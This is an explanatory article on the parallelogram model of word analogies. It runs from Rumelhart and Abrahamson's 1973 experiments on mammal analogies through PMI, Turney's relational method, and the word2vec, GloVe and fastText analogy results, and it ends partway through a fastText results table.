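# Word embedding analogies and the parallelogram model of semantic relations

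## What does it mean to solve an analogy with vectors?

A word analogy is a question such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Software can answer many of these questions by arithmetic on vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. It subtracts the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman*, adds the vector for *king*, and finds the word whose vector is nearest to the result. If the method works, that word is *queen*.

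The arithmetic is based on the parallelogram model, in which a relation between two concepts is the difference between their vectors. Psychologists proposed the model in 1973. It became famous forty years later, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) tested it in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* on word vectors that a neural network had learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. The network had no explicit training in grammar or meaning, but the arithmetic still worked far more often than guessing would.

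The shorthand A:B::C:D means "A is to B as C is to D". Here A is *man*, B is *woman*, C is *king*, and D is the missing word, *queen*. Each letter stands for both a word and its vector.

### Vectors, length and cosine

A vector is a list of numbers, and each number is a coordinate, so a list of three numbers fixes a point in ordinary space. Take four invented vectors:

- man = (0, 0, 1)
- woman = (0, 1, 1)
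- king = (2, 0, 1)
- queen = (2.1, 0.9, 1)

One can read the first coordinate as royalty, the second as femaleness and the third as being a person. Real word vectors typically have between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely has a meaning that anyone can name.

Addition and subtraction work coordinate by coordinate. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so *king* has length √(4 + 0 + 1) ≈ 2.24. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so for *king* and *queen* it is 4.2 + 0 + 1 = 5.2. It is high when both vectors have large values in the same coordinates.

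It also comes out high when the vectors are simply long, which is a nuisance. In vectors made from word counts, common words have longer vectors than rare ones, so a raw dot product would make common words look similar to everything. The usual fix is to divide by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine of *king* and *queen* is 0.932, and that of *man* and *queen* is 0.401. Doubling every coordinate of *king* would not change its direction, so its cosine with any other vector would stay the same.

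### Where the vectors come from

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word. Software learns it from the contexts in which the word occurs. The idea that contexts can capture meaning goes back to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has never met the word, but who sees it sautéed with garlic, served over rice and described as having leaves, will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* occur in similar contexts. Embedding methods apply a similar idea to many words, giving similar vectors to words that have similar contexts.

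The classic analogy experiments use static embeddings. Methods such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText give each word one vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so the *mouse* that eats cheese and the *mouse* that moves a cursor have the same vector.

Analogies depend on relational similarity, which is how alike the relation in one pair of words is to the relation in another, so giving similar words similar vectors is not enough to solve them. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) explained the difference to their participants with examples. *Kitten*:*cat* and *chick*:*chicken* have the same relation even though cats and chickens have little in common, whereas *chick*:*chicken* and *hen*:*rooster* have different relations even though all four words are about poultry. A method that measured only how similar the words are would get both comparisons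 wrong.

### The offset and the parallelogram

The parallelogram model gets from words to relations by subtraction. The offset of a pair is the difference vector B − A, the step that leads from the first word to the second. For *man* and *woman* it is (0, 1, 0): no change in royalty, one unit more of femaleness, no change in personhood. The model holds that A:B::C:D is a good analogy when

B − A = D − C, or equivalently D = B − A + C.

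The four words are then the corners of a parallelogram. The side from *man* to *woman* is parallel to the side from *king* to *queen* and has the same length. The equation also rearranges to C − A = D − B, so the sides from *man* to *king* and from *woman* to *queen* match too. Any parallelogram that represents "male to female" therefore also represents "commoner to monarch".

In the invented example,

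woman − man + king = (0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1) + (2, 0, 1) = (2, 1, 1).

No word sits exactly there, and in real embeddings one almost never does. Mikolov and colleagues therefore searched the vocabulary for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the landing point. The candidates here are:

| Word | Cosine with (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|
| queen | 0.999 |
| king | 0.913 |
| woman | 0.577 |
| man | 0.408 |

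So the answer is *queen*. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, named this rule 3CosAdd, and it became the standard test:

answer = the word X, other than A, B and C, with the highest cos(X, B − A + C).

The clause "other than A, B and C" matters a great deal in practice, though not in the toy example, because the nearest word in a real embedding is usually one of the three inputs or a variant of one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, *cherry*:*red*::*potato*:?, the unrestricted search returns *potato* or *potatoes* instead of *brown*.

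Mikolov and colleagues also rescaled every word vector to length 1 before doing the arithmetic. With the four toy vectors this lowers the cosine of *queen* to 0.930 and that of *king* to 0.755, and leaves the order alone. The rescaling has a useful side effect, which Levy and Goldberg pointed out. The dot product of X with B − A + C splits into three dot products, and for vectors of length 1 a dot product is a cosine. The length of B − A + C is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one comes first. Choosing the highest cosine with the landing point is therefore exactly the same as choosing the highest value of

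cos(X, B) − cos(X, A) + cos(X, C).

The method scores a word higher the more it resembles *woman* and *king* and the less it resembles *man*. For *queen*, the score is 0.539 (*woman*) − 0.401 (*man*) + 0.932 (*king*) = 1.070. Most of that total comes from the similarity of *queen* to *king*. The only part related to gender, 0.539 − 0.401, contributes 0.138.

### Three claims that one test runs together

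3CosAdd answers an analogy correctly when D is the word nearest to B − A + C by cosine similarity. This doesn't establish that the four words form a parallelogram, which requires the offsets B − A and D − C to point the same way and have the same length. If they do, D lies exactly at B − A + C, its cosine is 1, and no other word can score higher. But offsets learned from text match only roughly, so any of the three conditions (nearest word, same direction, equal length) can fail while another holds.

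Suppose *queen* is instead at (2, 3, 1), so that the step from *king* to *queen* is (0, 3, 0). This step is parallel to the one from *man* to *woman* but three times as long. The cosine of *queen* with the landing point drops to 0.873. If the vocabulary also includes *prince* at (1.8, 0, 1), close to *king*, its cosine with the landing point is 0.912. 3CosAdd therefore returns *prince*, and the test records a failure even though the two offsets are exactly parallel.

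The test can also succeed when the two offsets differ, which is the more worrying error for anyone who reads high scores as proof. Let A and B nearly coincide, at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.1, 1), and keep C at (2, 0, 1). The landing point is (2, 0.1, 1), which is close to C. If D is at (2.1, 0, 1), its cosine with the landing point is 0.999, and the test records a success unless some other word lies even closer. But the offset of the first pair is (0, 0.1, 0) and that of the second is (0.1, 0, 0), so they are at right angles. D was chosen because it is close to C, not because the two pairs share a relation. Linzen (2016) raised this objection in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, giving *scream* and *screaming* as an example of a pair close enough together for this to happen.

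Equal length is the easiest part of the model to overlook, because much of the later work compares offsets by their cosine, which ignores length. Chen and colleagues note that the original model required the offsets to be similar in both length and direction. They therefore used a second measure alongside the cosine, 1 − |(B − A) − (D − C)|, which falls if the offsets differ in either respect. In the first worked example, the offsets (0, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0) have lengths of 1 and 0.906. Their cosine is 0.994, but they score 0.859 on the second measure.

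An experiment by Levy and Goldberg shows how much the choice matters in real embeddings. They compared 3CosAdd with a rule they named PairDirection, which ignores the landing point and picks the D whose offset from C is most nearly parallel to B − A. On about 19,500 questions from Google, with the whole vocabulary as possible answers, word2vec embeddings got 62.7% right under 3CosAdd and 14.5% under PairDirection. Levy and Goldberg's explanation is that direction alone puts no limit on distance, so moving from *king* in the female direction leads to many female words unrelated to royalty. PairDirection did better, at 44.8% against 38.5%, when the task was to rank a short list of word pairs by how well they fitted a relation. The candidates on such a list are already close to each other, so direction is the main thing left to judge.

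Finding that the offsets are parallel is different from finding that the test picks the right word, and evidence for one is only indirect evidence for the other. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) also distinguishes the usual aim of predicting a fourth word from the aim of Petersen and van der Plas's 2023 work, in which they trained models to raise the cosine between the two offsets.

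### Counting which words occur together

None of this explains why vectors learned from text should form parallelograms in the first place. Any explanation has to start from the raw material, which is counts of words near other words. A co-occurrence matrix is a table of how often each pair of words appears close together in a collection of texts. "Close" is a choice: a common one is within four words on either side. *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, an earlier draft of the textbook chapter on the subject, has a small one from Wikipedia, with totals that treat these few words as if they were the whole language:

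| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 | 486 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 | 80 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 | 3,447 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 | 7,703 |
| total | 4,997 | 5,673 | 473 | 512 | 61 | 11,716 |

Each row is already a usable vector for its word. With only the columns for *pie*, *data* and *computer*, the cosine between *digital* and *information* is 0.996, while the cosine between *cherry* and *information* is 0.018. Methods such as word2vec represent the same kind of information with far fewer coordinates.

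Raw counts have a weakness, however: a frequent word occurs near everything. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, found *a* shortly before *doctors* 41 times in 15 million words of news text, and *doctors* shortly before *nurses* only 30 times. Nobody would say that *doctors* has more to do with *a* than with *nurses*. Their remedy was to compare each count with what chance would produce, using a quantity that now goes by the name of pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

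PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words together, and P(i) P(j) is the probability if they occurred independently. On this scale, *doctors* and *nurses* score 10.7, and *a* and *doctors* score 0.95. These scores use base-2 logarithms, so each extra point means the pair is twice as frequent relative to chance.

The small table contains all three cases that matter:

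- **Positive.** *Cherry* accounts for 486 of the 11,716 co-occurrences and *pie* for 512, so chance predicts about 21 meetings. The table has 442, about 21 times as many, and the PMI is 4.38. The words attract each other.
- **Zero.** For *digital* and *data*, chance predicts 1,669 and the table has 1,683. The PMI is 0.01, which is as good as independent. That looks odd for two computing words, but this miniature language consists of little else. Over a full vocabulary their PMI would presumably be well above zero.
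- **Negative.** For *cherry* and *computer*, chance predicts 207 and the table has 2. The PMI is −6.7, so the words occur together much less than they would at random.

Negative PMI values can be unreliable. If two words each appear ten times per million words, they would occur together by chance about once in ten billion, and Church and Hanks observed that none of their collections was large enough to show a rate below that. A count of zero, as for *strawberry* and *computer*, is a worse problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Many researchers therefore replace every negative value with zero and call the result positive PMI.

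With these tools, we can divide the "king and queen" result into questions that evidence can settle. Does the parallelogram hold in embeddings of real text, and for which relations? Does it describe how people judge analogies? Where it holds, why would counts of neighbouring words produce it? Do later language models, which give a word a different vector in every sentence, still use anything like it?

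## Where did the parallelogram model come from?

The vectors in the original parallelogram model came from people's judgements, not from text. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) wanted to explain how people answer a question when they have no stored answer to it. An American who is asked "Who is the father of your country?" may remember that it is George Washington. "Who is the mother of your country?" has no stock answer, so a person has to work one out from what the words mean and how they relate. Rumelhart and Abrahamson reserved the word "reasoning" for this process. They argued that a theory of reasoning needs a description of how memory is organised and a procedure that operates on it.

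### A map of thirty mammals

Rumelhart and Abrahamson took their description of memory from a 1969 study by Nancy Henley. She had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from each other, a total of 435 pairs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 10 (maximally different). She fed the ratings into a multidimensional scaling program, which searches for an arrangement of points in which the more dissimilar pairs lie further apart. Three dimensions gave a reasonable fit, with a "stress" of 9.4%, where zero would mean that the distances followed the order of the ratings perfectly. Rumelhart and Abrahamson labelled the dimensions size, ferocity and humanness. Lion and tiger are about 0.12 units apart in this space, camel and antelope about 0.5, and deer and elephant about 1.

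If similarity is distance on such a map, then an analogy is a similarity judgement in which direction matters as well. The model has three basic assumptions:

- Every concept in the problem is a point in the space.
- The ideal answer to A:B::C:? is the point I = C + B − A.
- The further an alternative lies from I, the less likely people are to choose it.

The last assumption uses ordinary distance, not the cosine of 3CosAdd.

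Rumelhart and Abrahamson illustrated the arithmetic with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube: *father*, *mother*, *son*, *daughter*, *uncle*, *aunt*, *nephew* and *niece*. These differ in sex, in generation and in whether the relative belongs to the direct line. With *son* at (0, 0, 0), *daughter* at (0, 0, 1) and *uncle* at (1, 1, 0), the ideal answer to *son*:*daughter*::*uncle*:? is

(0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1),

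which is the corner for *aunt*. For *aunt*:*nephew*::*mother*:?, the step goes from female to male and down one generation, and the same step from *mother* leads to *son*. The cube works perfectly because Rumelhart and Abrahamson assigned the coordinates by hand, and they presented it only as an appeal to intuition. The animals were a real test, since the ratings that fixed their positions had nothing to do with analogies.

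### Predicting people's choices

Experiment I used 30 problems made from animals drawn at random, such as *rat*:*pig*::*goat*:? with *chimpanzee*, *cow*, *rabbit* and *sheep* as the alternatives. In each problem, one alternative lay within 0.5 units of the ideal point, one between 0.5 and 1, one between 1 and 1.5, and one further out. Thirty-five psychology students ranked the four from best to worst.

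Students ranked the closest alternative first 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They ranked the next closest first about 18% of the time, and the most distant less than 5%. The lower ranks followed the same pattern, with students putting the most distant alternative last 60% of the time.

To predict the actual percentages, and not just their order, Rumelhart and Abrahamson needed a more specific rule. They took one from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which the chance of choosing an alternative is its share of the total attractiveness of everything on offer, and they assumed that attractiveness falls exponentially with distance:

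P(Xᵢ) = exp(−α dᵢ) / [exp(−α d₁) + exp(−α d₂) + … + exp(−α dₙ)]

Here dᵢ is the distance of alternative Xᵢ from the ideal point, and α sets how steeply attractiveness falls with distance. The best fit to the first choices was α = 2.9. At that value, people should pick an alternative about 4.3 times as often as one half a unit further away, whatever else is on the list. The predicted and observed numbers of students choosing each alternative correlated at .933. The same α also fit the second, third and fourth choices well, assuming that people remove their first choice and apply the rule again to what is left.

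This is a good result for a formula with one adjustable number, but Experiment I didn't compare the parallelogram with anything simpler. *Cow* and *sheep* both resemble *goat*, so a student who ignored *rat* and *pig* might still have rejected the chimpanzee. Resemblance to C can't explain all the results, because some problems had solutions far from C. For *fox*:*horse*::*chipmunk*:?, the listed solution was *elephant*. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 70.9% came from resemblance to C.

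### Different analogies with the same ideal point

Experiment II tested a more surprising consequence of the model. If choices depend only on distance from I, then A, B and C should matter only because they determine where I is. *Gorilla*:*deer*::*bear*:? and *beaver*:*sheep*::*dog*:? share no animals, but they have almost the same ideal point on Henley's map. People given the same four alternatives should therefore choose them in the same proportions for either analogy. Experiment I could not check this because it never gave two matched analogies the same list of alternatives. Experiment II also did not need the exponential formula, so it tested the three basic assumptions directly.

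Rumelhart and Abrahamson built twelve such pairs of analogies, with the two ideal points in each pair within 0.12 units of each other. Each pair had two lists of alternatives with no animal in common. For the pair above, one list was *cow*, *pig*, *tiger* and *monkey*, and the other was *donkey*, *camel*, *elephant* and *chimpanzee*. Half of the 44 participants saw the first analogy with the first list and the second with the second list, and the other half saw the lists swapped.

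For each list, a chi-square test measured how far the choices under one analogy differed from the choices under the other. If the analogy made no difference, the total across lists should have been around 60, the number of degrees of freedom, but it was 109.7. Rumelhart and Abrahamson called this "somewhat larger" than chance would give, but chance alone would produce a total that high only about once in ten thousand tries.

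They replied that a few comparisons caused most of the excess, and reported that without the two largest the total fell to 84.0 on 54 degrees of freedom. That figure seems to be a mistake that hurt their case, since subtracting the two largest values in their table (25.71 and 13.50) from 109.7 leaves 70.5, which chance would exceed about one time in fifteen. Even so, dropping the worst results after seeing them is a weak defence. Six of the 23 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about one.

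Some mismatch was inevitable because the ideal points in each pair were close but not identical. But each comparison had only about 22 people per analogy, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. The fair reading is close to Rumelhart and Abrahamson's conclusion that the ideal point predicts choices "to a first order of approximation". They also accepted that the particular analogy clearly interacted with the alternatives in isolated cases.

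The experiment also tested the exponential rule more directly. If the rule is right, the logarithm of the chance of choosing an alternative should fall in a straight line as its distance from I grows. It mostly did, except when the alternatives were closest together, which was also the condition with the fewest observations. But the slope α was between 1.6 and 1.7, down from 2.9 in the previous experiment, so half a unit of extra distance cut an alternative's popularity by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 4.3. Rumelhart and Abrahamson did not explain the drop.

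### Teaching animals that do not exist

If an analogy picks out a point, it should be possible to teach someone a new concept by naming that point. In Experiment III, Rumelhart and Abrahamson chose three empty spots on the map and named them BOF (between elephant and camel), DAX (near chimpanzee) and ZUK (between fox and wolf). The 25 participants received no description of these animals. For a problem such as *sheep*:*cat*::BOF:?, they guessed from four alternatives and then learned that the best answer was *bear*. There were 17 to 20 such problems for each animal.

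After the fifth problem, an average of 13.3 of the 25 participants chose the closest alternative, compared with 12.4 predicted using the α from Experiment II. Participants then rated how different each invented animal was from the 30 real ones. Their average ratings correlated with distance on the map at .95 for BOF, .90 for DAX and .92 for ZUK. These correlations were similar to those for real animals in Henley's original data, which ranged from .86 for the gorilla to .98 for the camel, even though participants had met the invented animals only in analogies.

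This is the most impressive of the three results because participants applied what they had learned from analogies to a different task. The result was weakest for DAX. When Rumelhart and Abrahamson added the new ratings to Henley's and ran the scaling again, BOF and ZUK were about 0.15 and 0.13 units from their intended positions, but DAX was 0.28 away. In their written descriptions, most participants made DAX a small, furry animal like a rabbit or a beaver, and hardly any mentioned a chimpanzee. Caramazza, Hersh and Torgerson viewed the descriptions more favourably in *Subjective Structures and Operations in Semantic Memory* (1976), writing that the references to size and ferocity matched the animals' positions on the map.

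### How far the model was meant to reach

Rumelhart and Abrahamson reported similar results for colours, but they doubted that a space of this kind could represent every relation, and they did not offer the parallelogram as a general theory of analogy. Henley's mammals are close to an ideal case for coordinates because they all belong to one category and differ on a common set of attributes. A hierarchy is less suited to coordinates, and Rumelhart and Abrahamson asked where the word *animal* would go on the map.

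In 1973, Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith made an early attempt to go beyond one category. They tried analogies between birds and mammals, using a separate map for each. Caramazza and colleagues objected that the two maps might not have the same dimensions. A bigger problem was that none of the wrong answer choices was close enough to the right one to test the vector hypothesis, so a much cruder rule could have found the right answers.

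*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes how research in the 1980s turned from four-term problems to analogies between whole systems, such as electric current and flowing water. Gentner's own theory, structure-mapping, treats an analogy as an alignment of relations, including relations between relations, such as "causes". It is not obvious how a single difference vector could represent relations between relations.

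### Choosing a near neighbour

In 1993, Sadler and Shoben proposed the most direct challenge to the parallelogram model, a rule that doesn't use direction. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) describes how the rule completes A:B::C:?. The answer is something close to C if B is closer to A than C is, and something close to B if C is closer.

This nearest-neighbour rule, which uses distance from C but ignores direction, often agrees with the parallelogram. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so when A and B are close together, D must be close to C, and a person who looks near C will often find it.

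The two can give different answers with the toy vectors from the previous section. *Man* is closer to *woman* than to *king*, so the nearest-neighbour rule favours words near *king*. If the vocabulary includes *prince*, at (1.8, 0, 1), that becomes the answer because it is the nearest word to *king*. *Queen* is still much closer than *prince* to the ideal point by ordinary distance, the measure Rumelhart and Abrahamson used.

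Sadler and Shoben found that their rule predicted people's choices better than the parallelogram did for occupational terms such as *librarian*. Like mammals, occupational terms are too small a domain to settle the matter, but the result shows that Experiment I also needed to test whether looking for something similar to one of the given words would predict people's choices as well as the parallelogram or better. Peterson and colleagues later made this comparison using modern word embeddings and people's responses.

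### Phrases instead of subtraction

Peter Turney's Latent Relational Analysis drops a different part of the model. Rumelhart and Abrahamson derived the relation between two words from the positions of the words. Turney, in *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (2006), gave each pair of words a vector of its own, built from the phrases that join them in text. The method works in five main steps, which he illustrated with *quart*:*volume*:

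1. Take the pair and add variants by swapping in similar words, such as *gallon*:*volume* and *liter*:*volume*. Keep the three variants that occur together most often.
2. Search about 50 billion words of web text for short phrases that begin with one word of the pair and end with the other, such as "volume in quarts".
3. Turn the phrases into patterns by replacing some of the words between the pair with wildcards, and count how often each pair occurs with each of the 4,000 commonest patterns, in both orders. This gives every pair a row of 8,000 numbers.
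4. Compress each row to 300 numbers with singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarising a large table with fewer columns.
5. Compare two pairs by the cosine of their rows. Do the same for their variants, and average the cosines that are at least as high as the original one.

For *quart*:*volume* and *mile*:*distance* the original cosine was 0.525 and the final average 0.677. The next best choice in that question, *friction*:*heat*, reached 0.428.

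Turney tested the method on 374 multiple-choice analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each question gives one pair of words and asks which of five other pairs has the most similar relation.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| Best measure of similarity between single words | 35% |
| Earlier method with 64 fixed joining terms | 47% |
| Latent Relational Analysis | 56% |
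| College-bound students (estimate) | 57% |

The 35% is a useful comparison for the nearest-neighbour rule because Turney obtained it by scoring how similar A is to C and B to D. That works for *mason*:*stone*::*carpenter*:*wood*, where a mason resembles a carpenter, but not for *traffic*:*street*::*water*:*riverbed*, where traffic is nothing like water. The SAT had enough cases like the first for word similarity to beat guessing, but too few for it to come near the methods that compared relations. The student figure is less exact a benchmark than it looks, because it is the average for verbal SAT questions in general and students were never given these particular 374.

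Turney's method is implausible as an account of how people think, and he didn't offer it as one. Holyoak and colleagues remark that people probably can't search a large text collection for every pair of words they meet. The method also requires the two words to appear together in short phrases. For four of the SAT questions, neither the given pair nor its variants did, so the program skipped them. Subtraction doesn't have this requirement, because any two words with vectors have an offset, even if they have never appeared in the same sentence.

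## What did word2vec, GloVe and fastText embeddings show?

Henley needed ratings of 435 pairs to place 30 mammals on a map. Rating every pair in a vocabulary of a million words would take about 500 billion judgements. Software can learn word embeddings from ordinary text without such ratings, and in 2013 researchers began to test the parallelogram model on whole vocabularies.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested word vectors from a recurrent neural network, which goes through a text word by word and predicts the next word. Training adjusts each word's vector to improve the predictions. The test had 8,000 questions about word forms, such as *good*:*best*::*smart*:?. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013) reported that such vectors, with 640 dimensions and a vocabulary of 82,000 words, scored 35% on this test. The network had taken about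 eight weeks to train on one processor, and they wanted a much faster method.

### Skip-gram: real neighbours against random words

The network's hidden layer, which sits between input and output, took most of the computing time, so Mikolov and colleagues removed it. The resulting software, word2vec, offers two methods. CBOW (continuous bag of words) predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

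Skip-gram gives each word two vectors: a word vector v for when it is in the middle, and a context vector u for when it is a neighbour. Training looks for the vectors that make this quantity as large as possible:

(1/T) Σₜ Σₛ log P(wₜ₊ₛ | wₜ)

Here T is the number of words in the text and wₜ is the word at position t. The step s runs from −m to m, leaving out 0, so the inner sum covers m neighbours on each side. P(wₜ₊ₛ | wₜ) is the probability that the model assigns to a neighbour, given the middle word. For a middle word i and a neighbour j, it is

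P(j | i) = exp(uⱼ · vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · vᵢ),

where k runs over the whole vocabulary. The higher the dot product of uⱼ and vᵢ, the more probable the neighbour. The denominator makes this expensive, because every prediction needs a dot product with every word in the vocabulary.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the prediction with an easier task called negative sampling: telling real pairs of neighbours from random ones. For each real pair, the software draws a few random words n and uses the following in place of log P(j | i):

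log σ(uⱼ · vᵢ) + Σₙ log σ(−uₙ · vᵢ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The first term increases as the dot product of the real pair increases, and the terms in the sum increase as the dot products of the random pairs decrease. For example, a dot product of 2 contributes log 0.88 = −0.13 if the pair is real and log 0.12 = −2.13 if it is random.

The software draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 100 times as common as another comes up only about 32 times as often. It also skips most occurrences of very common words such as *the*. At the usual setting, it skips 98.6% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5% of the text. In one comparison, with 15 random words per real pair, skipping them cut training from 97 minutes to 36 and left the analogy score unchanged at 61%.

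### The Google analogy set

The earlier test covered only word forms, so Mikolov and colleagues built a larger one, which researchers usually call the Google analogy set. It has 19,544 questions of 14 types:

- **Semantic (8,869 questions, five types).** These cover common capitals, capitals of the whole world, currencies, American cities and their states, and male and female family terms. An example is *Athens*:*Greece*::*Oslo*:*Norway*.
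- **Syntactic (10,675 questions, nine types).** These cover comparatives, plurals, past tenses and other changes of word form, as in *great*:*greater*::*tough*:*tougher*. Nationality adjectives such as *Swiss* are also in this half.

Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs for each type by hand and then combined them into questions. The city questions come from only 68 pairs but number about 2,500, so the test contains far fewer separate facts than questions. The scoring rule was 3CosAdd, and only an exact match counted, so a synonym of the right answer was marked wrong.

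They first compared methods using the same 320 million words of text, the same 82,000-word vocabulary and 640 dimensions:

| Method | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| CBOW | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

The recurrent network learned something about word forms but very little about capitals and currencies. Skip-gram, though simpler, did much better on the semantic questions.

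More text and more dimensions improved accuracy, but mainly in combination. With a 30,000-word vocabulary and 50 dimensions, increasing the training text from 24 million to 783 million words raised CBOW's score from 13.4% to 23.2%. With 600 dimensions, the same increase raised it from 24.0% to 50.4%. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000 dimensions and a million-word vocabulary, was trained on 6 billion words of Google News and got 65.6% of the questions right.

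A smaller skip-gram model, given *Einstein*:*scientist*, completed *Picasso* with *painter* and *Messi* with *midfielder*. Given *copper*:*Cu*, it completed *gold* with *Au* but incorrectly completed *uranium* with *plutonium*. Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using a single pair raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. This would make sense if each pair's offset were a noisy version of a shared offset.

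### GloVe: fitting the logarithms of counts

Skip-gram goes through a text one window at a time. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counted all the co-occurrences first and then fitted vectors to the counts. They also began with the question of what the difference between two word vectors ought to represent. Their example was *ice* and *steam*, with probabilities from a 6-billion-word collection:

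| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near *ice* | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| Probability near *steam* | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The probabilities themselves are hard to interpret, since *water* is common near both words and *fashion* is rare near both. The ratio is clearer. It is high for a word that goes with ice, low for one that goes with steam, and close to 1 for words that go with both or neither. Pennington and colleagues therefore wanted the offset between two words i and j to encode these ratios:

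(vᵢ − vⱼ) · uₖ = log [P(k | i) / P(k | j)]

The logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, so subtracting vectors can represent the ratio. The dot product of *ice* minus *steam* should be about 2.2 with the context vector of *solid*, −2.5 with that of *gas*, and nearly 0 with that of *fashion*.

The equation holds if vᵢ · uₖ = log P(k | i) for every pair of words. This probability is the count Xᵢₖ of word k near word i, divided by the total count for i, so its logarithm is log Xᵢₖ minus a number that depends only on i. GloVe puts that number into a constant bᵢ, and adds a constant b′ for each context word so that the two roles are symmetrical. Writing j for the context word again, training then makes the following as small as possible:

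J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (vᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

This is weighted least squares, which multiplies the squared error for each pair of words by a weight f. The weight is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts X below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. A pair that occurs together once gets a weight of about 0.03, since a single occurrence is weak evidence. A pair that never occurs together gets a weight of zero, which also avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The final embedding of a word is the sum of its two vectors, v + u.

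The argument explains what one offset represents, but it doesn't show that two pairs should have the same offset. That would also require the ratios for *man* and *woman* to match those for *king* and *queen*.

GloVe reached 75.0% on the Google set, the figure that people usually quote. The main English results were:

| Embedding | Words of text | Vocabulary | Dimensions | Semantic | Syntactic | All |
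|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, trained by Mikolov and colleagues | 1 billion | 692,000 | 300 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Skip-gram, trained by Mikolov and colleagues | 6 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 66.1% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Skip-gram, trained by Pennington and colleagues | 6 billion | 400,000 | 300 | 73.0% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| GloVe | 6 billion | 400,000 | 300 | 77.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| GloVe | 42 billion | 2 million | 300 | 81.9% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

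Only the third and fourth rows compare the methods using the same text, vocabulary and number of dimensions, and GloVe leads by 2.6 points in that comparison. Its 75% score also reflects training on seven times as much text.

The kind of text mattered as well. GloVe scored 80.8% on the semantic questions after training on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia, more than it did after training on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and newswire combined. Pennington and colleagues thought this was probably because so many of the questions are about cities and countries, and Wikipedia has fairly thorough articles on most of them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe's accuracy was below 30% on BATS, a broader analogy test.

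### fastText: words as sums of their parts

Word2vec and GloVe treat *walk* and *walking* as unrelated symbols. Any connection between them has to come from the contexts in which they occur, which is a problem for rare forms and for languages with many endings. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, addressed it by giving vectors to short sequences of characters. Their software, fastText, represents a word as the sum of the vectors of its sequences:

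v_w = Σ z_g

The sum runs over every sequence g in the word w, and z_g is the vector of that sequence. If a hyphen marks each edge of the word, the three-character sequences of *where* are -wh, whe, her, ere and re- (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The full set includes sequences of three to six characters and the whole word. Training is otherwise skip-gram with negative sampling, with this sum as the word vector. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a later version that adds the average of the sequence vectors to a separate vector for the word.

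Bojanowski and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia in several languages, with a vocabulary of every word that occurred at least five times. They used the Google set for English and similar sets for the other languages:

| Language | Syntactic: skip-gram | Syntactic: fastText | Semantic: skip-gram | Semantic: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 52.8% | 77.8% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
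| German | 44.5% | 56.4% | 66.5% | 62.3% |
| English | 70.1% | 74.9% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Italian | 51.5% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 52.3% |

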